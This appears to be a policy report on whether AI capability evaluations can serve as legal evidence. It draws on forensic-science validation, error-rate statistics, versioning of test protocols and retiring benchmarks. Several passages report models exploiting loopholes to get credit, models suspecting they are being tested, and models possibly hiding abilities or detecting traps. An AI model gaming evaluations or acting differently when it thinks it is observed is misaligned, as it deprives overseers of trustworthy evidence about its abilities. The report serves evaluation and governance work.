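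Questioning a witness is less useful when software does the measuring. In *State v. Chun* (2008), drivers in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath instrument that the state had adopted. The state's Supreme Court had software firms for both sides examine the source code, and they found a fault that could produce a wrong result when the instrument took a third breath sample. The court ruled that the instrument was reliable overall, but ordered a software correction and set further conditions on the instrument's use. The process took more than two years, but it gave every driver in the state the benefit of one thorough examination. Coxon, the English driver who suspected a software conflict, could not have obtained such an examination alone.

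### What a challenger would need

A legal right to contest an AI result is worth little without information, and different challengers need different things.

| Challenger | Likely complaint | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A developer facing a penalty | The test overstated the model's abilities, or the evaluator departed from the protocol | Full logs, the scoring code, the exact protocol version, a rerun and the chance to question the evaluator |
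| A rival company | The developer passed by using a weak test or reporting only its best result | The registered plan, every attempt, the budget and the list of assumptions |
| A member of the public harmed by a model | The developer's tests missed or ignored the danger | The version that did the harm, the developer's unpublished results, and an expert they can afford |

Developers will object to sharing most of this. DSIT reports that AI companies often withhold information from the firms they hire to check their systems, to protect trade secrets or security, and a company would be even warier of an opponent in court. As a possible solution, DSIT mentions a trial of secure enclaves by AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. These are sealed computing environments where a tester can examine a system without taking away its secrets. A court could also follow *Chun* and give independent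 experts access under a confidentiality order. That would also protect secret test items, which a developer could otherwise use to train its next model.

Somebody also has to keep the model, because nobody can rerun the test if the developer has deleted the version that caused the harm. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years, but a log can't show what the model would have done with a larger budget.

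### The costs of waiting for a dispute

Different judges can reach different conclusions about the same method. If ten judges each had an 80% chance of accepting a sound protocol, all ten would accept it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* criticises judges for ignoring the text of Rule 702 and describes the resulting inconsistent rulings as "roulette wheel randomness". Capra thinks *Daubert* itself is partly to blame, since judges who want to be lenient and judges who want to be strict can both find support in it.

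Courts are also slow, and usually see a test only after someone has suffered harm. The Bendectin families' case ended in 1995, two years after the Supreme Court's ruling, when the appeals court applied the new standard and rejected their experts again. An AI developer can release several generations of models in two years. A regulator can act before a release, but without approved protocols or evaluators it needs enough experts of its own to judge each submission in days.

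The most serious objection to judging each result when it is used is that courts have admitted weak forensic methods this way. A California appeals court admitted bite-mark comparison in 1975, reasoning that jurors could look at the photographs and models for themselves. In 2016 the US President's scientific advisers concluded that the method was far from scientifically valid. Judicature cites a 2006 ruling that allowed an expert to testify that a method for matching shoe prints had an error rate of zero. In 2013 a federal judge let a firearms examiner claim 100% certainty, citing a long tradition of allowing such testimony. Capra writes that most courts have kept to their precedents even after two national scientific reports criticised forensic methods.

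Waiting to judge each result until it is used doesn't prevent weak methods from becoming entrenched. Once an appeals court has accepted a method, later judges tend to cite the ruling instead of examining the science again. Unlike a certificate, which can carry an expiry date, a precedent lasts until someone with enough money and evidence persuades a court to abandon it. A legislature that preferred case-by-case judgement could partly address this by requiring anyone who offers a result to prove the method's validity again for each new generation of models, even if courts had already accepted it.

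## Can an AI test be shown to be valid, and stay valid once it is known?

Under any of the three approaches, somebody has to show that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Depending on the approach, that is the authority that lists a protocol, the approved evaluator, or the developer or claimant who relies on the result. Forensic science is a good guide to how much evidence this takes, because two official reviews in the United States found that much of the evidence for the validity of forensic methods was missing.

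### The 2009 and 2016 reviews

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), traces the doubts about forensic methods to DNA testing. By 2016, DNA evidence had exonerated 342 defendants. In many of those cases, experts had told juries that hair, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints pointed to the defendant with high certainty. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. In 9 of 80 cases, the hairs came from different people.

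Congress asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to examine forensic science. Its 2009 report concluded that much of the forensic evidence prosecutors introduced, including bite marks and firearms comparisons, had no meaningful validation or known error rates. The committee blamed the system more than individual analysts. Laboratories worked in isolation, training was uneven, and there were few published studies of the methods that laboratories routinely used.

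President Obama asked PCAST in 2015 what else scientists could do. Its members reviewed more than 2,000 papers and judged individual methods, which made the 2016 report more contentious. Laboratories complained in the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories' *Response to the report Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that it portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavourably. The blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016) covered prosecutors' charge that PCAST had usurped the role of the courts, and ran posts criticising PCAST's sampling statistics. But PCAST had left decisions on admissibility to judges and addressed only what scientists would accept as proof.

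### Valid in principle and valid in use

PCAST separated two questions that expert witnesses had tended to treat as one. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, different examiners agree, and the answers are right at a measured rate that is good enough for the intended use. For "validity as applied", the examiner in a particular case must have shown, in tests with known answers, that they can use the method, must have followed it in that case, and must not claim more certainty than the studies support. PCAST meant these two standards to match the requirements in Rule 702 for reliable methods and reliable application.

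The misconfigured router in Zero Energy was an error in applying the test method. If success on simulated networks turned out to be a poor guide to success on real ones, the method itself would be at fault, and even a perfect set-up would not fix that.

Approving evaluators mainly addresses how a test is applied. PCAST said that accreditation, certification, written protocols, proficiency tests and professional experience can't replace evidence that a method works, and that pseudosciences have such practices too. This is a difficulty for an authority that wants to license IVOs before validated methods exist. Kalkar and colleagues, who favor this approach, accept that widespread use and professional acceptance are not enough to make a method credible.

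PCAST also distinguished objective methods, where a machine or any trained person follows exact steps, from subjective ones that depend on judgement. Researchers can check an objective method step by step, but for a subjective one they have to treat the examiner as a "black box", supply many problems with known answers, and count the mistakes. Most AI evaluations combine the two kinds of method. For example, a computer can check whether a model recovered a password, but the evaluator's skill at elicitation affects whether the model recovers it. A validation study therefore has to test evaluators, tools and scoring together.

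### Error rates for fingerprints and firearms

For a century, examiners described fingerprint matching as infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. He assumed that every mistake had been discovered. PCAST looked for studies whose organisers knew the right answers, and found only two properly designed to measure examiners' accuracy.

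In the FBI's study, published in 2011, 169 examiners each received 100 pairs of prints. The organisers chose the non-matching pairs by searching a database of 58 million people's prints for close lookalikes, since police often find suspects through such searches. The other study, which the Miami-Dade police completed in 2014, did not choose lookalikes this way, which should have made it easier, but its examiners made far more errors.

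The table counts false positives, where an examiner declared a match between samples from different sources. The last column is the upper 95% confidence bound on the false positive rate, which PCAST thought jurors should hear.

| Study | How it worked | False positives among definite answers | Estimated rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | Separate pairs, with lookalikes | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
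| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | Separate pairs, no database search for lookalikes | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four older studies | The right gun was always among the choices | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade | The right gun was missing for 2 of 15 samples | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 15 separate comparisons for each of 218 examiners | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

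The older firearms studies had a serious flaw. Examiners compared a set of bullets or cartridge cases with samples from a few guns, and the right gun was always included, so they could get a perfect score by picking the closest match. In a real case, the right gun may not be among those tested. When researchers stopped guaranteeing that it was included, the measured error rate rose roughly a hundredfold, although the examiners' method had not changed.

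The Miami-Dade fingerprint study suggested that 35 of its 42 errors might be clerical. Leaving those out would cut the estimated error rate to 1 in 137. PCAST refused to do so, because researchers who drop inconvenient results afterwards can reach almost any rate they like. The same objection applies to leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy, unless the protocol already had a rule for it.

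PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is valid in principle but produces more errors than most jurors would expect. Firearms comparison fell short in 2016 because only one well-designed study had tested it, and no journal had published that study. Other methods had even less evidence to support them. According to *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, an article in Judicature, test data still give no reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted.

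The average error rate in the Ames study hid large differences between examiners. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 errors. Together those five compared about 50 pairs from different guns, so they were wrong about 40% of the time, while the other examiners made two errors in more than 2,100 comparisons. All 218 could have testified under a list of approved methods, but a proficiency test would probably have caught the five.

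Multiplying two examiners' error rates gives the chance that both are wrong only if their errors are independent. PCAST made this point in reply to the Justice Department, which had suggested that multiplying the rates shows a shared mistake to be very unlikely. Both examiners may misjudge the same difficult pair of prints. Similarly, two AI evaluators who each miss a dangerous skill 10% of the time would both miss it 1% of the time if their errors were independent. If they use the same public tools and similar prompts, the figure could be nearer 10%.

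### The arithmetic of an error rate

A test that has made no mistakes so far may still make them. Suppose it has been right in n independent trials, and call its true error rate e. The usual method finds the value of e at which so clean a record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no errors in 10 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to about 10% with no errors in 30 trials, 3% in 100, and about 1% in 300.

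The most serious error in an AI evaluation is usually clearing a dangerous model. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 5% of the time, researchers would need to test 59 independent dangerous models and catch every one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Running the test 59 times on one model would only measure how consistent the test is on that model. Few models have the most dangerous skills, and successive versions from one company are hardly independent, so planting such skills in models may be the only practical way to get enough of them.

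A test's results also depend on how non-answers are counted. A third of the Ames comparisons between different guns were inconclusive. The false positive rate is 1.5% among definite answers but 1.0% if inconclusive results count as correct. PCAST preferred the higher figure because jurors normally hear only about definite answers. AI evaluators have a similar problem with refusals. If a model refuses 90 tasks out of 100 and solves the other 10, its score is 10% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Neither score is a good measure of how it would perform with its safeguards off.

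An error rate is also not the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, which is what an official needs in order to decide whether to act. That depends on how likely the danger was before the test. PCAST gives the formula:

Probability of danger after a positive result = BF / (BF + POR)

BF is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, divided by the share of harmless models it flags. POR is the prior odds against a model being dangerous. Suppose a hacking test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, so BF is 18. If one model in ten is dangerous, POR is 9 and a flagged model has a 67% chance of being dangerous, or 18/(18 + 9). If one in a hundred is dangerous, POR is 99 and the chance is 15%, or 18/(18 + 99). Either chance could justify requiring a report, but neither would meet a 90% threshold for a shutdown order.

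### How scoring and harness move AI results

AI evaluators rarely publish error rates of this kind, but they have shown how much a score can change when the model stays the same.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Its initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had sometimes used loopholes to get credit, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

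Both ends of such a range can be defended, because a model that cheats hasn't done the work but might have been able to do it honestly. Whether cheating counts as success or failure, like the size of the token budget, could therefore determine whether a law covered the model.

The harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during long tasks.

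OpenAI's playbook recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might build. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either the same harness for every model or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker that the safeguards are meant to stop. On this view, the 62.7% is better for ranking Astra against its rivals, and the 99.9% is better for judging what it can do.

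OpenAI benefits from high scores, which help sell its models, and it asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding harness. But following the advice also makes its models more likely to cross a legal threshold, so the advice isn't merely self-serving. A regulator could adopt most of it. Like "a fingerprint comparison", "a score on ARC-AGI-3" describes a method too vaguely for anyone to validate it. Someone first has to specify the harness, the budget and the rule on cheating.

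### Several evaluators, one test

PCAST's requirement that different examiners reach the same answer could be applied to AI by having several evaluators run the same protocol on the same model. Few evaluators publish results that others could compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% margin in 51.9% of cases.

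That last figure is a reason for caution, not an error rate, because nobody planned these comparisons and the organisations may have used different prompts or settings. Readers often can't tell whether they did, because 96.5% of the results, counted by model, benchmark and measure, lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

A planned study could follow the Ames design. A measurement institute could prepare 15 models, some with a planted skill and some without, and give them to 20 evaluators with a single written protocol. Each evaluator would report "present", "absent" or "inconclusive" for each model. Unlike in the Ames study, the share of models with the planted skill should vary between evaluators, so that nobody can work out the last few answers from the earlier ones. PCAST's other conditions carry over easily. The organisers would settle the analysis in advance, have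 no stake in the outcome and release the data, and another institute would repeat the study.

Some evaluators should also retest the same models months later under new names. The FBI retested 75 of its fingerprint examiners on the same prints after about seven months. None repeated a false match, but they repeated about 30% of their false exclusions, which suggests that some false exclusions come from how an examiner works rather than from chance.

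Twenty evaluators and 15 models would give 300 verdicts. If all were right, the formula would put the error rate below about 1%. That bound is too low, because one evaluator's errors tend to cluster, as the five examiners' did. The cost looks manageable. At Zero Energy's median price of $168 a run and 85 runs per verdict, the total would be about $4.3 million, close to the $4 million PCAST requested for NIST to evaluate forensic methods. Runs on small open-weight models would probably cost much less.

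A study of the most advanced models would need the developers' help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that replicating a result requires stable access to the same model, even after the company has replaced it. Evaluators also need time. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Twenty evaluators couldn't take turns in that time, so the developer would have to give them access in parallel or keep the version available for months after release.

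Agreement between evaluators would not show whether success on a simulated network predicts success on a real one. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem because they can't cause reactor accidents to check the computer programs that predict them. Kalkar and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance calls for comparing such predictions with experimental data. Results from a cyber range could similarly be compared with those of authorised attacks on real networks. Until someone does this, an authority should approve a range only as a measure of performance on that range.

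### Leaked items and models that notice a test

Test items can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI calls this contamination, and also uses the term for cases where a model with web access finds the answers during the test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of tasks without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to 30% of them. If it solves 40% of the rest, it will score 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) and meet a 50% pass mark that it would otherwise miss.

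Leaked test material can mislead a regulator in either direction, depending on the test. On a test of hacking ability, leaked answers inflate the score and cause a false alarm, which burdens the developer but might be tolerable. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer that has seen the requests can train the model to refuse those and little else. The model then looks safer than it is, so leaks do the most harm in tests that developers use to show compliance.

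Keeping the questions private helps prevent leaks, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested because the scenario seems artificial. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead the company to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples without the threat. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

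People also perform differently when they know they are being tested, and PCAST cites evidence of this among fingerprint examiners. Its preferred remedy was blind testing, which US airport security does by sending concealed weapons through its checkpoints. The AI equivalent would mix test requests with ordinary users' requests. That is feasible for short questions but much harder for a 15-hour attack on a simulated company.

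Further training can sometimes reveal an ability that a model is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws, but not for abilities that humans don't know how to demonstrate. They see a similar limit in traps, where testers give a model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave. If the model misbehaves, the test has found a problem, but a model that behaves well may have detected the trap.

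### The dispute over secret criteria

The US government is keeping more than test questions private. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of the most advanced models. The secrecy covers the evaluation criteria, the companies involved and the "trusted partners" who help.

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that this secrecy defeats the purpose of outside testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. He argued that nobody can tell whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, so a pass does not reassure people who worry about AI risk, and a company that fails can be suspected of having lost political favour. He considered such a framework worse than none.

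There are serious reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of a hacking or weapons test could help an attacker, as Londoño accepts. Developers could also train their models on the tasks if the list were published. Officials might add that companies will share more about their models if the results stay confidential.

But the argument about training supports keeping the tests secret from developers, and by Londoño's account the evaluated companies may be the only outsiders who know what the tests cover. If so, the secrecy keeps the criteria from researchers but not from the companies with the most reason to prepare for them. The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain why the definition of a "covered model" has to be secret. Londoño's verdict still seems too strong, because officials can learn about a real danger from a test that nobody else can inspect. But they couldn't expect anyone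 to accept the result as proof of safety, and a judge applying *Daubert* would have no error rate to examine.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell when a test is too easy. The president of the leading American firm that supplies proficiency tests to crime laboratories said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community". PCAST wanted testers to publish the problems after each round so that outside scientists could judge whether they were adequate.

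### A public method with private items

A middle course is to publish the method and keep the tasks and answers private, though a few independent reviewers could inspect them. The public part would cover the skill being tested, the rules for writing tasks, the harness, the budget, the scoring, the pass mark and the results of validation studies. Before testing, the authority could also publish a digital fingerprint of the private file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could later use it to confirm that nobody had swapped the tasks.

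The authority could also measure leaks directly. It would write 400 tasks, publish 200 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. Since the two halves should be about equally hard, a model that does much better on the published half has probably seen it. Chance alone would produce a gap of over 10 percentage points in fewer than 5% of cases.

When an evaluator sends a private test task to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the task. A contract can forbid the developer to keep it, and the sealed computing environments that AISI and Anthropic have tried could enforce that ban. Without such protection, the authority should use each task only once, because the developer may have kept it, and a pool of 1,000 tasks would then last for only five tests of 200. Publishing the used tasks, as PCAST recommended, would add little security risk.

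Cyber ranges are the hardest tests to protect, since a range such as Zero Energy is a single network rather than a pool of questions. Between tests, AISI could change the machine names, the passwords and some of the routes. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers could record every step the model took and train the next version on that record. After a few tests, an authority would have to build a new network or stop treating a high score on the old one as evidence of general hacking skill.

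## How protocol versions should be dated, replaced and retired

Zero Energy will soon have a second version that differs from the first. If a law relied on Zero Energy, an official would need to know which version applied on the day a developer ran it, and a version rule settles that in advance. An authority that approves evaluators instead of protocols needs a similar rule, because evaluators' methods also go out of date. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence for that reason.

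### The parts of a version rule

The United States has had such a rule since 1994 for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The government sets the requirements in Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and federal agencies may protect sensitive information only with modules that have passed. The table lists the parts a version rule needs, with examples from the move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. The dates come from the 2019 Federal Register notice and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*.

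| Part | Question it settles | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Which test is this? | "FIPS 140-3", tied to the 2012 and 2017 editions of two international standards |
| Frozen archived copy | What exactly did it require? | Numbered documents, though readers must buy the international standards |
| Publication date | When could everyone read it? | May 1, 2019 |
| Effective date | From when does it count? | September 22, 2019; laboratories could submit results a year later |
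| Overlap | When do both versions count? | New submissions under either version from September 2020 to September 2021, or to the end of March 2022 with an extension |
| Sunset date | When does the old version stop counting for new uses? | September 21, 2026 |
| Deciding body | Who can change any of this? | The Secretary of Commerce approves the standard; NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme |

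The archived copy has to be complete enough for someone to rerun the test years later. For an AI protocol, it must include the tasks, the scoring code, the harness and an image of every simulated machine. If an AI model judges the answers, the archive must include that model too, since a company can alter or switch off a judge that runs on its own servers. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the archive can hold a copy of its weights.

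The identifier has to specify the version of anything the protocol borrows. FIPS 140-3 takes most of its requirements from international standards, and one commenter feared that this would bind the United States to whatever later editions contained. NIST replied that it would cite a specific edition and could adopt a different standard if a revision proved inadequate. Seven commenters also worried that researchers and small organisations would have to pay for the international standards, whereas anyone could read FIPS 140-2 for free. An AI authority could avoid this cost to readers by publishing its own text.

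Each date also needs to refer to a specific event. Under FIPS, that event is the laboratory's submission of its report. For an AI protocol, the start of the first scored run seems better, because the developer can't move it afterwards. The developer should also register its choice of version before that run. Otherwise it could use the overlap to try both versions and submit the more favorable result.

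Even a careful agency can publish inconsistent dates. NIST's transition page gives September 21, 2026 as the last day for FIPS 140-2 in its text and September 22 in its schedule. The same mistake could be more serious for an AI evaluation protocol, because a shutdown order might depend on the exact day the protocol was retired.

### Which changes need a new version

Any change that could alter a verdict needs a new version, including changes to the tasks, scoring, harness, token budget, number of runs or pass mark. A change that affects no verdict, such as fixing a typing error or clarifying an instruction, is a correction.

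Even a bug fix, such as correcting Zero Energy's router, can alter verdicts. The authority could keep a panel of ten reference models, some of them close to the pass mark, and rerun the panel after every change. If any model crossed the pass mark, or the average moved by more than chance would explain, the change would need a new version. At 85 runs per model and Zero Energy's median price of $168 a run, each check would cost about $143,000. Smaller models and shorter tasks would reduce the cost.

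NIST's log of guidance for FIPS 140-3 marks some changes as administrative updates and others as major rewrites. In April 2026, NIST rewrote the definition of "non-reconfigurable memory" and replaced a ten-year period with the module's sunset date. The standard kept its number throughout. That works because the log is public and dated, so a laboratory can work out which guidance applied to an old report. A regulator relying on an AI result would want the same kind of log, plus the panel's scores before and after each change.

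### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-2 took effect in 2001. NIST reviewed it after five years, as planned, but found no consensus on a successor until a new edition of the international standard appeared in 2012. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Development* records a revised draft in December 2009, a request for more comments in August 2012, and an August 2015 request for comments on using the international standards. Seventeen organisations and individuals answered the 2015 request, and only one opposed a revised standard. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, 18 years after its predecessor. NIST says it contains few major technical changes.

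The transition then took another seven and a half years. Before laboratories could test anything under the new version, NIST had to write seven supporting documents, update the exam that testers must pass, and issue guidance on applying the standard. It released that guidance on September 21, 2020, one day before it began accepting submissions. A year later it stopped taking submissions under the old version, except from manufacturers that had signed with a laboratory by June 15, 2021. It stopped taking those in April 2022. Existing FIPS 140-2 certificates could stay active for up to five years, and any still active were due to move to a "historical" list on September 21, 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the same date.

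An overlap is useful only if people can get what the new version requires. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) follows OpenSSL, a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenSSL gained encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, but the matching certificate did not arrive until November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records Hurst had collected covered those methods. According to Hurst, organisations that must use validated modules can therefore face a deadline they have no way to meet. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a review can last up to 24 months before a submission risks having to start again.

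An AI authority could tie the sunset date to evaluators' readiness. For example, the old version might stop counting six months after at least three evaluators had shown they could run the new one. The authority would also have to set a final date, or evaluators who preferred the old version could delay the change indefinitely.

NIST can also retire part of a standard. It gives each outgoing algorithm a last submission date and a second date when modules that use it move to the historical list. For one family of methods for agreeing on a secret key, NIST set those dates 18 months apart, at the end of 2020 and in July 2022. For encryption with Triple-DES, an old cipher, the dates were one day apart for FIPS 140-3 modules, and FIPS 140-2 modules did not have to move. An AI authority could likewise drop one set of leaked tasks and leave the rest of a protocol in force, though it would have to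 recalculate the pass mark.

NIST used to print its lists of approved algorithms in numbered publications. It moved them to web pages so that it could update them more quickly, according to its *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods*. The requirement to use an approved algorithm stays in the standard, and the list can change without a new standard.

### How the EPA replaces a test method

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps its list of test methods in a regulation, which makes changes slower. Under the Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works must test what they discharge, generally with methods on this list, which names the edition of each. To change the list, the EPA publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule. Its 2017 update took 30 months from proposal to final rule, its 2021 update 19 months and its 2024 update 14 months. Much of each update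 consisted of newer editions of methods already on the list.

Laboratories can avoid the wait in two ways. They can make limited changes to a listed method without asking for approval, if they keep records showing that the changed method performs as well as the original. Anyone can also apply for approval of a different method, called an "alternate test procedure", by submitting data that compare it with a listed one. The EPA can approve the alternative for limited use, such as by one laboratory, or for use nationwide.

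The first route is not available for what the EPA calls method-defined analytes, which are the closest match to AI tests. "Oil and grease", for example, means whatever the prescribed solvent extracts from the water, since no single substance has that name. Another solvent would extract something slightly different. Because the original solvent damages the ozone layer, the EPA tested possible replacements alongside it on real samples. It approved a method using hexane in 1999 and withdrew the old methods in 2007. For about eight years, results from the old or new methods could count.

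A success rate on Zero Energy is method-defined in the same way. An authority that replaces a range therefore has to decide again where to set the pass mark, and it should say openly that it has done so instead of carrying over the old number.

### Time Horizon 1.1 as a bridging study

A bridging study runs the old and new versions on the same models. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its first time-horizon suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed the software that ran the tasks, then estimated new time horizons for models it had already measured.

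| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | About a third lower |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | 56% higher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 11% higher |

Suppose a law had imposed a duty on any model with a time horizon above three hours. The same GPT-5 model would have been exempt under the first version and covered under the second. No single conversion factor would have prevented this, because the new suite changed the three models' estimates by different amounts and in different directions. The authority could only have published both figures and chosen a new threshold.

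In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its statistical modelling. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the suite kept the name Time Horizon 1.1. That is reasonable for a research group that publishes its reasons. Under a law, the correction would have needed a new version number, because it could change a model's value by more than the change of suite had changed Claude Opus 4.5's.

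A bridging study for legal use should change one thing at a time, running the old tasks on the new software before introducing the new tasks. It also needs more models than METR's three examples above. If two versions agree on all 12 models in a study, they could still disagree on up to 22% of future models, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). Few authorities will find the 59 models needed to bring that upper limit under 5%, so they should expect some verdicts to change.

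### SWE-bench and FrontierMath

SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks the repairs with automated tests. In 2024 OpenAI had people review a sample of the tasks. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers found 38.3% of the sampled tasks described the problem too vaguely and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct repair. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample and released the remaining 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

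In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the cleaned version too. Its audit of 138 tasks that models often failed found that at least 59.4% still had tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that the leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the full set, so a model that repaired every bug properly could have lost up to 16 points. If a law had set a pass mark of 90%, some models might have reached it only by remembering the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

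FrontierMath had similar trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 corrected problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish the best models.

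In both cases the organisation behind the test found and announced the faults itself, though it had no legal duty to do so. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and that a test's creators may protect it because their reputation is tied to it.

### Criteria for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven grounds for what they call deprecation, which means no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models:

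- Saturation: scores are close to the maximum.
- Contamination: models have memorised test items.
- Statistical bias: for example, most of the right answers are "harmless", so a model can score well by always giving that answer.
- Annotation errors: the answer key is wrong too often. One review found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed from the virology part of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.
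- Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters, such as unscrambling words as a test of reasoning.
- Invalidated assumptions: for example, a test asks a model to find one fact in a long text when real users need it to combine several.
- Semantic drift: the words or labels have changed their meaning.

Retiring a benchmark takes three stages. First, the benchmark's creators or a government body assess it against the grounds for retirement and decide whether to retire all or part of it. They then publish a report that gives the affected version, the reasons, the timetable, any replacement, and how to read past scores. Finally, the assessing body notifies users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared. Anyone who disagrees should have a contact person, a deadline for an answer, a chance to propose a partial retirement, and a review board of independent experts. San Joaquin and colleagues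 suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and that developers be required to update their published reports when a benchmark is added to it.

They also want benchmark authors to write a retirement plan for each benchmark when they create it. This takes little work and would suit a regulator well. The regulator could refuse to add a protocol to the approved list until its author had specified how it would be retired.

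San Joaquin and colleagues' criteria leave a lot to judgement. They compare the criteria to case law and leave the thresholds for later. This is sensible for research, but a developer that has spent months preparing for a protocol needs to know how many errors would cause it to be retired, and an authority with no set number can always find a reason to delay retiring it. A regulator could set provisional figures, such as a review when errors affect 5% of the items, and adjust them with experience.

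### When to retire a protocol early

The same fault can matter a great deal for one legal use and little for another.

| What happens | If a high score brings duties | If a good result is evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model passes | Keep the protocol; the duty now covers them all | Check whether the test has become too easy |
| Items leak | Replace them at the next update; false alarms may rise | Suspend the protocol |
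| Someone finds errors | Rerun the reference models and issue a new version if any verdict changes | The same |
| A model causes harm that the test should have predicted | Lower the threshold or replace the test | Suspend the protocol and investigate |

Researchers and regulators have different needs in the case described in the first row. Epoch retired Tier 4 because it no longer separated the best models. A regulator that wants to know which models can take over a network doesn't need to rank them, so it has no reason to retire a test just because most models succeed at it.

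Missing one dangerous model doesn't prove that a test is bad. If a test with a true miss rate of 5% is used on 20 dangerous models, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰) and about an 8% chance of missing three or more. The first miss is a good reason to suspend the test and look for the cause, and a third would be strong evidence that the claimed 5% rate was wrong.

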